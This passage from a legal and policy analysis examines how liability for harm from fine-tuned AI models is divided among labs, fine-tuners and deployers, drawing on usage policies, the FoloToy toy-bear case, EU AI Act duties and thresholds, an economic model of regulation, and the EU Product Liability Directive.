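A permissive licence does not reduce a fine-tuner's responsibility to the people its product affects. A firm that fine-tunes a model for medical triage owes patients the same care whether it starts from Llama 4 or a model under Apache 2.0, because that duty comes from the general law. A developer that chooses Apache does lose evidence for its own defence, since it cannot point to a licence clause that prohibited unsupervised triage, although it could still warn against that use in the documentation.

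### Disclaimers and indemnities

The patient did not agree to the lab's terms. Anthropic applies its policy even to the end users of other companies' products, but those rules can hardly bind a patient who has never seen or accepted them. A contract between the lab and the firm binds those two companies and cannot by itself remove her claim against either of them.

A disclaimer can still affect her claim indirectly. Google warns builders not to rely on its service for medical advice, and a warning like that supports a developer's argument that it took only a permitted risk.

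An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a court orders the lab to pay the patient $1 million, and the firm has agreed to an indemnity as broad as the one in Meta's licence. The patient collects from the lab, which then tries to recover the money from the firm. If the firm is bankrupt, the lab bears the loss. The indemnity changes who finally pays, but it doesn't affect the answers to the four questions about responsibility.

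The usage rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google contain no indemnity clause, but suppliers normally put such clauses in the main service contract. American courts often require clear wording before they let a company pass on the cost of its own negligence, and product liability law can limit which liabilities a contract may exclude.

### Whom the rules protect

Private rules, like statutes, have purposes, and one policy can serve several. Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as "meant to protect individuals". If the clinic chain skipped the required review, the heart attack would be the kind of harm the requirement was meant to prevent. A clinician would probably have changed a reply that advised rest for a tight chest.

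Moonshot's credit clause, by contrast, exists mainly to give Moonshot recognition. If the maker of a large product concealed its use of Kimi K2.5 and the product then injured someone, the maker would have broken the licence. The omission would make it harder for investigators to find the base model for paired testing, but it would not help them attribute the injury to the maker.

The bans on using a model's output to train competitors are harder to classify. OpenAI says its ban is for safety, because training on outputs can transfer capabilities without the safeguards. That danger is real, but the ban covers only models intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI's own. A model trained on the same outputs for an unrelated purpose could be just as poorly safeguarded, so the ban seems to protect OpenAI's business at least as much as the public.

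A rule in a usage policy is private even if it was written to protect the public, so breaking it is not the same as breaking a statute such as the *Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act*. A victim usually has to show that the general duty of care required the same precaution, and can use the policy as evidence. If the clinic chain agreed to have clinicians review the app's advice, it would struggle to argue in court that nobody had thought of this precaution.

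Using a developer's policy against the developer is less straightforward. American courts tend to admit a company's own rules as evidence of what it knew and could do, but not as the legal standard, because treating every internal rule as a legal duty would give companies a reason to write fewer or weaker ones. A claimant suing OpenAI would cite the company's description of its terms as setting "a reasonable bar for acceptable use".

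OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all either prohibit medical advice or require a professional's involvement, which suggests that unsupervised triage falls short of what the industry considers careful. Similar rules at several leading companies are stronger evidence of this than one company's policy would be.

A company that follows common practice can still be liable, however. In *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932, two tugs without working radios missed storm warnings and lost the barges they were towing. An American appeals court held the tugs' owner liable even though many other owners did not supply radios either. Likewise, a fine-tuner could not excuse failing to test for emergencies by showing that its competitors skipped the test too.

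### FoloToy's talking bear

OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy, which makes the toy bear Kumma, is the best-documented case of a developer enforcing its policy against a deployer, though it did not keep the bear off the market for long. The consumer group PIRG described its tests of the bear in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025). In conversations lasting up to an hour, Kumma explained sexual positions and asked about the user's preferences, according to AFP. OpenAI told reporters that its policies prohibited any use of its services to "exploit, endanger or sexualize" anyone under 18, according to The New York Times' *FoloToy AI toy bear ‘Kumma’ speaks of sex, knives and pills*. FoloToy said it would withdraw the bear for a safety audit.

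It is unclear which model the bear used afterwards. AFP found that FoloToy's website named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. By the time of a PIRG report in March 2026, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but OpenAI said FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy might have made a false claim, opened an account under another name or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

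For the same report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, PIRG tried to sign up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number, Landymore reports. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

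In November 2026, PIRG published tests of seven AI toys. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. The filters in both toys became less reliable in longer conversations, so a maker that tested only short chats could easily have missed the problem.

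Kumma's improvement suggests that a toymaker can prevent such answers, but not how. Better filters may have helped, and so may a different model.

Researchers ran these tests, and no child was injured. Suppose, though, that a five-year-old asks the original Kumma how to light a match, follows its instructions and burns her hand. FoloToy chose a general-purpose model, put it in a toy and sold the toy for children. It could have tested the bear's answers first. Care in designing a talking toy should include preventing it from giving a child dangerous instructions. The girl's decision to light the match does not excuse FoloToy, because a five-year-old cannot knowingly accept the risk of a burn.

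OpenAI's position is less certain. Its ban on endangering minors shows that it foresaw this kind of misuse. The ban helps OpenAI to some extent, because it did more than a developer that ignores the danger, and developers may normally assume that customers keep their promises. But having foreseen the misuse, OpenAI would find it harder to justify only writing a rule, especially if it knows that some of its customers are toymakers.

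OpenAI also offers builders moderation tools, and it told PIRG that it runs classifiers, programs that automatically flag harmful messages. But it did not ask new customers whether they were making products for children. According to its changelog, OpenAI required developers to register their applications until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. Individual reviews may have become impractical as the number of customers grew, but asking one question at sign-up would take little effort. OpenAI could then apply stricter filters to any product that a customer had declared to be a toy.

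If the toymaker lied, OpenAI's defence would be stronger, because a company that asks a sensible question and receives a false answer has better grounds for relying on its customer than one that never asks. The defence would weaken again if the toymaker openly advertised that the bear runs on OpenAI's model.

The suspension should count for little in a claim over an earlier burn. The Hangzhou court inferred from the Ultraman platform's later blocking that the platform could have acted sooner. But Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars using later precautions to prove earlier negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix problems. A claim over a burn after the suspension would depend mainly on whether OpenAI had taken reasonable steps to keep FoloToy from coming back.

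Pressure has since shifted to retailers. Giella (2026) reports in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* that Amazon removed many AI toys in early December 2026 and said that brands needed its approval before selling them. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* reports that California will soon ban the sale of such toys for four years. Amazon's approval scheme is the kind of advance check that PIRG found missing at most of the model companies, though Amazon has not explained how the scheme will work.

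### Where the terms ask too much of builders

R.J. Cross of PIRG accuses AI companies of "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away". Landymore reports that OpenAI had earlier described keeping minors safe as the toymakers' responsibility. The criticism is fair where a developer keeps useful powers and does not use them. It is less fair as an objection to giving builders any duties, because many of those duties concern things only a builder can decide.

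Google, for example, makes builders responsible for choosing safety settings that suit their product. A toymaker knows that a question about matches probably comes from a small child, whereas Google may see only the question. Builders are likewise better placed to arrange clinical review or decide which files an AI agent may open. A builder that handles these choices carelessly adds a risk of its own, so it is responsible under the risk-creation test as well as the contract.

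Other terms make builders responsible for harm they can't control. Google makes customers "solely responsible" for what its agentic services (services that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) do. Its examples are all things the customer controls, such as granting access to data and supervising the agent. But "solely" would also cover an agent that deleted a clinic's records because of a fault in Google's model. Under the tests, Google would be responsible for that harm if it had carelessly created the fault and the clinic had taken sensible precautions.

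Anthropic's review requirement can shift responsibility further, to an individual employee, because under its policy the qualified reviewer "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the advice. That is reasonable for a doctor with time to read each reply. But if the clinic chain gives one nurse 300 replies an hour to review, the chain has created most of the risk that she will miss a dangerous one. Anthropic also requires the review to be "meaningful", so a chain that makes such review impossible has itself broken the policy.

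An outright ban can also leave builders with too much of the responsibility if the developer knows that many people ignore it. Google forbids the use of its models in apps for children, yet PIRG found at least five toys advertised as using Gemini models, according to Landymore. The advertisements may be false, but once Google knows about them, it has a clear reason to check and can no longer assume that its customers obey the ban.

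The terms could discourage testing builders ought to do. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumventing its safeguards, although it allows model evaluation within its rules. Anthropic requires prior authorisation for attempts to make its models produce harmful outputs. Both have good reason to stop strangers from attacking their systems. But to check whether its model still refuses dangerous requests, a fine-tuner has to send it some, and a cautious lawyer might advise against this without written permission. A developer that expects builders to answer for their products should expressly allow them to test those products, including with requests the finished model ought to refuse.

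## Which duties the EU AI Act gives to whom when a model is modified

A company that follows its supplier's usage policy can still have duties under the EU's AI Act, which applies to anyone who puts an AI model or system on the EU market. The Act has separate rules for models and systems. Under recital 97, a model is only one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface. In the health example, the lab's base model and the firm's fine-tuned version are models, and the clinic chain's app is a system. A fine-tuner can make a model much more dangerous without coming under the rules for models, and a deployer may take on the heaviest duties for systems by changing one sentence in a prompt.

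### The duties of a model provider

The rules for models apply mainly to their providers. Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must do four things, according to the European Commission, which enforces this part of the Act:

- keep technical documentation about the model's design, training and testing for the authorities
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do
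- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the training content

Article 54 adds that a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to, for example, public health or security. Article 55 then requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A single missed heart attack is not a systemic risk, but the weakness that caused it might be if thousands of health apps shared it.

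Developers of free, open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or inform downstream companies, unless the model poses systemic risk. A firm that fine-tunes a smaller open model may therefore learn little from the developer about the model's weaknesses, so the firm has more reason to run its own tests.

### The one-third threshold

The Act's articles do not specify when a fine-tuner becomes a model provider. Recital 109 states only that, after a modification, a provider's duties "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Hacker and Holweg point out that "provider" here could mean the original developer alone or anyone who fine-tunes a model. They prefer the second reading, partly because a developer often knows nothing about other companies' fine-tuning.

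The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a high threshold for treating a fine-tuner as a provider. Anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The main sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

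If a modifier cannot know or estimate the compute used to train the original model, the guidelines set a fixed threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it does not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) lists these figures without mentioning that they are fallbacks. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the normal threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, or 50 times the systemic-risk fallback. A company that plans to retrain such a model heavily should therefore ask the developer how much compute was used.

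Few fine-tuners will cross the threshold, but Cursor may have done so with Composer 2. A Cursor employee put the base model's share at a quarter. If that means a quarter of the total computing, Cursor used about three times as much as Moonshot had used for the base model, which is nine times the threshold.

A modifier that crosses the threshold must document its changes and the new training data, but not the whole model. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet all the Article 55 safety duties for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The threshold applies only to companies other than the original developer, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). A developer that retrains its own model remains the provider however much computing it uses.

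A company can also become a model provider without changing the model. If a developer explicitly excluded use in the EU, whoever builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU becomes the model's provider. Without an explicit exclusion, the developer remains the provider even if it released the model only outside the EU. A small health-technology firm that overlooked such an exclusion might have to document how another company trained the model, even though that company never described the training.

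### A fine-tuner below the threshold

If the lab trained its base model with 10²⁵ operations and the health-technology firm fine-tunes it with 10²¹, the firm has used 0.01 per cent as much computing as the lab. It would need more than 3,000 times that amount to cross the threshold. The firm is therefore not a model provider, even if its training has destroyed the model's safeguards.

The guidelines treat the amount of computing only as an indication of a significant change, and the Commission says it will assess each case individually. In principle, a fine-tuner that used very little computing but made a model far more useful for building weapons could therefore count as a provider. But the Commission also says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and the only circumstance it specifies is using more than a third of the original computing. A firm that fine-tunes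 a model that then gives bad medical advice is unlikely to count as a provider.

The risk-creation test leads to a different result because it depends on how much danger a party added, not how much computing it used. If the firm sold its model for triage without testing it on emergencies, it created a disapproved risk, whether it had used 0.01 or 40 per cent of the computing used for the original model.

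The two tests conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different purposes. Most of the duties in Article 53 concern documents about training, and the amount of computing used is a reasonable guide to how much new training there is to document, but a poor guide to danger. The Commission states that the guidelines apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws, so a court deciding who should compensate the patient need not treat the firm as blameless just because it is not a model provider.

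Crossing the threshold might not have protected the patient. If the lab's model fell just short of being classed as a systemic risk, Article 53 would have required the firm to describe its consultation transcripts but not to check whether its model recognised heart attacks.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) observes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must keep the documentation up to date when a modification falls below the threshold. It adds that a fine-tuned model may have biases and risks that nobody has recorded. Orrick thinks the implicit answer is that the original developer remains responsible for complying with the Act, even though it did not make the change. But the Act does not require fine-tuners to tell the developer what they have done.

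Orrick suggests that developers fill this gap by contract. A developer could require its customers to report fine-tuning, supply documents, allow audits and pay any fine that results from their own breach. This could work for a developer with known customers but is hardly practical for one that releases open weights. Extra contract terms could also cost a developer its open-source exemption, because the guidelines require that others be free to use, modify and redistribute the model. The guidelines do allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

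The name a company gives a modified model may affect its duties more than the amount of computing it used to modify the model. Orrick, drawing on the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, suggests that a company may become the provider if it markets a modified model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems. They argue that a company offering "PromptCompany-GPT" uses its reputation to win trust and should accept the duties that go with it, while a company that chose an invented name such as "UnicornGPT" could avoid them.

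On this view, the health-technology firm would be a model provider if it sold its version under its own name. This view is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers rarely become providers. It would also make the firm's duties depend on branding, which does not affect how the model answers a patient. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

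### Proposals for a better threshold

The Commission defends the high threshold as a way to support innovation by letting the vast majority of developers build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. A rule that made every fine-tuner a provider would create a lot of paperwork for harmless changes. The threshold's weakness is that it also exempts dangerous changes that fall below it.

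Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to meet the safety requirements that Article 55 sets for such models. The organisation would be exempt because it was not the original developer, and the original developer would not have to test the new version because it had not done the fine-tuning. The rules for high-risk systems would not apply either, because producing hate speech does not by itself make a chatbot high-risk.

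Hacker and Holweg consider two ways to decide which modifications are substantial before proposing their own. Regulators could presume that all fine-tuning is substantial until thorough tests show that the risks have not materially changed. This accounts for the unexpected effects that even light fine-tuning can have, but many small companies could not afford the tests. Alternatively, regulators could rely only on the amount of computing used, as the Commission proposed. This is predictable, but it ignores changes to prompts, filters and document collections, which involve no training.

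Their own test keeps the one-third threshold and adds "consequence scanning", a structured but fairly simple review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the threshold or if the review found major risks. A modifier whose system searches an ordinary company archive would not normally become a provider, but one whose system searches the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would not usually make the modifier a provider, but fine-tuning on data with a known bias would.

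This would catch the organisation that trained on hate speech. It might miss accidental damage from harmless-looking data unless the review also repeated the developer's original safety tests.

If the threshold were improved, the duties it triggers would need to improve too. Hacker and Holweg propose applying Articles 53 and 54 to fine-tuners that increase ordinary risks, and Article 55 only to those that increase systemic risks. If the health-technology firm's transcripts made the model more likely to miss emergencies, the firm would probably fall into the first group, and its main duty would be to document the transcripts. Requiring the firm to test the model for its intended use would help patients more.

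In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) starts from four principles for dividing duties: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the control principle, a party's responsibility grows with its control over how the AI is designed or works. Under the foreseeability principle, duties belong to whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent the harm. For example, a lab can foresee that a language model may produce disinformation, and a deployer controls whether a human checks the answers.

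Both principles support requiring the firm to retest its model, but the one-third threshold follows neither principle. Teichmann suggests that a better criterion might be how much the model's behaviour has changed, or whether it is used for a high-risk purpose.

The control principle is less convincing when Teichmann uses it to explain the lighter duties for open-source models. Losing control of a model after release does not excuse a developer from taking precautions beforehand. The Act partly reflects this, because an open-source developer must still meet every duty in Article 55 if its model poses systemic risk.

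### High-risk systems and Article 25

The rules for systems depend much more on use. The Act treats a system as high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring or the triage of emergency patients. A system can also be high-risk if it is a product that needs an independent assessment before sale, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it sufficiently accurate and allow for human oversight. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

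AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, on a Commission information site, gives three ways in which another company can take over these duties:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies may divide the duties differently by contract.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

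A modification is substantial if the original conformity assessment did not cover it and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's purpose. The amount of computing used does not matter. For example, Hacker and Holweg consider a company to be the provider of a high-risk system as soon as its personnel department uses ChatGPT to make a first selection from a few job applications, even if a person checks every result.

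The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must help the new one. Under amendments that the European Union adopted in July 2026, this help includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Google's ban on clinical use might be clear enough. A policy that permits medical advice if a professional is involved would be much weaker evidence of such a restriction.

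Separately, the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a model or other component for it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not. The provision also lacks the exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, so banning those uses in a usage policy may not be enough to avoid the duty.

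For hosted models, this duty is close to the duty to warn supported by the fine-tuning experiments, because a lab could list the known failures and give the clinic chain access for testing. It is unclear how the duty would work for open weights, because a developer cannot sign an agreement with everyone who downloads its model, and some of them may never ask for one. Companies that breach either duty now risk fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

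Deployers, as the Act defines them, have lighter duties under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, arrange human oversight, train staff, monitor how a high-risk system performs and stop using it if it poses a risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to Teichmann. If the logs included the system prompt and the patient's exact message, investigators could use them for paired testing.

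Article 50 covers some systems that are not high-risk. Providers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. Deployers, as the Act defines them, must disclose deepfakes, certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest, and the use of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

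If the clinic chain failed to tell patients that they were talking to AI, that failure would normally have little to do with the heart attack. It would matter more if the patient had trusted the advice because they believed a nurse was answering, since disclosure helps people judge how far to rely on what they read.

### The health app under both sets of rules

The clinic chain's app is probably high-risk. It decides how urgently patients need care, which resembles emergency triage, and software that interprets symptoms may also be a medical device that needs independent assessment. A general wellness app that never discussed symptoms might fall outside both categories. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Act Update* that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification will influence regulators' decisions but are not strictly binding.

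Assuming that the app is high-risk and the relevant rules apply, the duties would be as follows:

| Company | Rules for models | Rules for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Provider under Article 53, and under Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk | Probably has to agree in writing on information, access and help |
| Health-technology firm | Probably none, because it used 0.01 per cent of the original computing | Has to agree in writing on information, access and help |
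| Clinic chain | None, because it did not change the model | Provider of the app, with the full set of duties; also a deployer in the Act's sense |

The clinic chain was the app's provider from the start, without relying on Article 25, because it built the app around the firm's model and offers it under its own name. It must therefore test the finished product, including its own instruction on hospital referrals. The chain was also in the weakest position under the risk-creation test. The duty to manage risks exists to protect patients' health, so a missed heart attack is the kind of harm it should prevent. Whether a breach also supports a claim for compensation depends on other law.

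The firm's duties are much lighter than its contribution to the danger would justify. In the invented tests, its fine-tuning and the chain's prompt were far more dangerous together than apart, but only the chain has to test the combination. The firm must agree to supply the information the chain needs, but it has little to supply if it never tested its model on emergencies. The Act also does not specify whether the lab must make an agreement with the chain, with which it has never dealt, or only with the firm.

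Suppose the firm sells a finished triage app that has passed its conformity assessment, and the chain adds only the sentence telling the app to refer fewer patients to hospital. In the invented tests, such a change made dangerous answers much more common. If the firm's assessment did not cover such instructions, the chain has probably made a substantial modification and become the app's provider. It would have become one without doing any training, even though the firm's 10²¹ operations of training did not make the firm a model provider.

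If the firm had anticipated the change and let customers set the referral threshold within safe limits, it would normally remain the provider, and a clinic that stayed within those limits would only be a deployer under the Act. The firm would have to show that the app was safe at every setting it allowed. This division makes sense because the firm can test the settings once for all its customers.

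The Act imposes few duties when a system is neither high-risk nor covered by a ban. It may require only transparency for a companion chatbot for adults, even if a fine-tuner has trained the chatbot to keep lonely users talking. For harm caused by such a system, the general duty of care remains more important than the Act.

### Dates and enforcement

Only part of this allocation is in force. The duties of general-purpose model providers began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments did not change these dates, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*.

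The transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers of generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The Commission has published guidelines on transparency, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The rules for high-risk systems, including Articles 25 and 26, start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. If the patient used the clinic chain's app in December 2026, neither the chain nor the firm had duties under those articles, although medical device law could already apply.

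A system that reaches the market before the relevant date can remain outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing all their older systems at once, but it also gives the clinic chain a reason to launch early and postpone any redesign, including one that would help the app recognise heart attacks. It is unclear whether a new system prompt or a newer base model would count as a significant design change.

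CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain. These guidelines could answer several of the questions about the health app. They would be most useful if they listed which changes to prompts, documents and weights an original conformity assessment can cover in advance.

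Which authority enforces the Act also depends on who developed the model and who provides the system. The July 2026 amendments give the AI Office sole authority over most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order a company to keep data and impose daily penalties. The clinic chain's app would fall outside this authority, both because medical devices are excluded and because the chain did not develop the model. National authorities would therefore supervise the app, while the Commission would supervise the lab's model.

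This makes an investigation harder when several companies have changed the product. The national authority would examine the app, but the lab would have the evidence about the base model, and a firm with few duties under the Act would have the evidence about the transcripts. Authorities have to cooperate, but they cannot recover training records that no one was required to keep.

### Whether regulating one company makes another do less

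If most safety duties fall on the clinic chain because it knows how patients will use the app, the lab might spend less on safety, expecting the chain to make up the difference. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this possibility with a mathematical model of two companies. A general-purpose developer first brings a product to some level of safety, and a specialist then improves it for a particular use. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

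In the simplest version, β₀ is the safety level that the developer reaches and β₁ is the final level. The developer receives a share δ of the revenue, r is the revenue from each unit of safety, and c₀ and c₁ determine how expensive safety is for each company. Their profits are:

- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so each additional unit costs more than the last. Suppose r is 4, the companies share revenue equally, and c₀ and c₁ are both 1. Each company then earns 2 from every unit of safety in the finished product. Without regulation, each adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than it would earn. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each company makes a profit of 3.

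Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to sell only products with a safety level of at least 1.6, a standard the companies already exceed. The developer can now contribute nothing and rely on the law to make the specialist reach 1.6 alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.2 because it has no costs. The specialist's profit falls to 0.64, which is still better than leaving the market. The rule therefore lowers the product's safety to 1.6.

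| Rule | Developer's contribution | Specialist's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| At least 1.6 for the finished product | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| At least 1.1 from the developer and 2.2 for the finished product | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The last row shows why rules for both companies can work better. Neither company would do more on its own, because it would bear all the extra cost and receive only half the extra revenue. When the law requires both to do a little more, each benefits from the other's effort, so the product becomes safer and both companies' profits rise.

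A strict rule for the specialist alone would not backfire in the same way. If the finished product had to reach a safety level of 3, it would be safer than before, but the developer would contribute only about 0.55, just enough for the specialist to break even. Laufer and colleagues likewise find that regulating only specialists can help a developer take more of the joint profit.

They also study a version in which companies choose both safety and performance. In their numerical example, one developer supplies three specialists, and a safety standard for the specialists alone makes the product less safe in two of the three fields. Adding a standard for the developer avoids this.

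The result is theoretical, and several of its assumptions could fail in practice. In the model, regulators can measure safety as a single number and strictly enforce the standard. Real labs also have other reasons to invest in safety, such as their reputation, competition from other labs and the risk of lawsuits from victims. One of the researchers writes in *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East) that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

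The AI Act regulates both labs and the companies that build on their models, but for models without systemic risk it comes fairly close to the one-sided rule that backfires. The clinic chain must meet a safety standard, while the lab mainly has to provide documents. Article 55 gives developers of the most powerful models safety duties, but these concern systemic risks and may not require a lab to test whether its model misses heart attacks.

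The health-technology firm is in a better position than either company in the mathematical model because it can sell a fine-tuned model with no safety standard of its own and leave the clinic chain to find the faults. A requirement to retest fine-tuned models for their intended use would remove much of that advantage, and the firm could test the model once instead of leaving every clinic to do it.

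## Who pays compensation under the EU Product Liability Directive and national law

If the clinic chain breaks the AI Act, it may have to pay a fine, but the injured patient receives none of that money. To get compensation in the EU, she can argue that the app was a defective product or that one of the companies was careless. Claims over defective products fall under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, while claims over carelessness depend on national law.

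The Directive imposes strict liability, so a manufacturer must pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Lawyers used to dispute whether software was a product, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). The Directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a customer's device or as an online service, and counts companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers.

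### Start date and national laws

The Directive covers products first sold or put into use after 8 December 2026, a date the European Union corrected in May from 9 December. Older products stay under the 1985 directive. If the clinic chain launched its app in November, the new rules would not apply to it. It is less clear whether they would apply if the chain later replaced the app's base model.

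Member states have until 9 December to write the Directive into national law, and many will be late. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve more countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, but Austria had no government bill as of 4 December, Januschewsky reports.

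If a country misses the deadline, the patient cannot normally enforce the Directive directly against a private company. She has to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### What the patient can claim for

The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used only for work, and the loss of data that is never used for work. The patient can claim for her heart damage, which is a personal injury, and for the income she loses because of it. National law decides whether she receives anything for pain and suffering.

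In *Liability of Generative AI for Outputs Drawing Experience on Internet Intermediary*, Feng notes that the Directive does not cover infringements of copyright or personality rights. In the earlier cases, it would therefore not have helped Ultraman's rights holder or the lawyer whom Baidu's AI falsely described as a convict. A woman depicted in a fake nude could claim under it only if she had suffered a medically recognised psychological injury and could show that the image app was defective.

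Feng also argues that a model's output is not a product. The clinic chain might therefore say that the app's advice to rest was only information. The patient's best reply is that the app is the product, and that a triage app is unsafe if it gives dangerous advice too often.

Nobody can expect such an app to be right every time, and it is not defective just because a better one exists. In the invented tests, the finished app gave 40 dangerous answers in 1,000, which the chain would find hard to defend. The lab's base model gave one, which seems much closer to what people can reasonably expect.

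### Manufacturers, component makers and modifiers

The clinic chain is the app's manufacturer because it developed the app and offers it under its own name. It is also liable for defects in the components it built in, so it cannot tell the patient to sue the firm or the lab instead. She may also sue them if the model they supplied was defective and made the app defective. A component can be an online service that the product needs to work, so hosting a model instead of releasing its weights should not protect the lab.

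A company can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it to others. Product safety law decides whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee.
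- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing one or increases the risk.

The Directive defines "control" broadly. A manufacturer has it if it authorises or consents to a modification, or if it can supply software updates. A lab that sells fine-tuning on its own servers arguably authorises each customer's retraining. If so, the lab could not escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the base model.

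Open weights are harder to classify. A permissive licence allows people to modify the model, but the lab knows nothing about any particular modification. Treating the licence as consent to everything strangers do with the weights would be a very broad reading of "authorises", although the Directive's definition does not rule it out.

The health-technology firm would probably be a manufacturer whatever the answer for the lab. It developed and sold its own model, which should be enough even if it did the fine-tuning under the lab's control.

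The Directive excludes free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who uploads a LoRA as a hobby is therefore exempt, but a company that builds the LoRA into a paid app is liable for the app. Free supply still counts as commercial if it forms part of a business, so a lab that releases open weights to attract customers to its paid services would probably not be exempt. Januschewsky, a software developer, takes a similar view of free tools on a company's website, but is not completely sure.

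### The attribution test in the defences

Article 11 lists the defences, and a company that relies on one must prove it. Two of them divide responsibility along the supply chain:

- **Component maker.** It is not liable if the finished product's defect is "attributable to the design of that product or to the instructions" that the product's manufacturer gave it.
- **Modifier.** It is not liable if the defect behind the injury was "related to a part of the product not affected by the modification".

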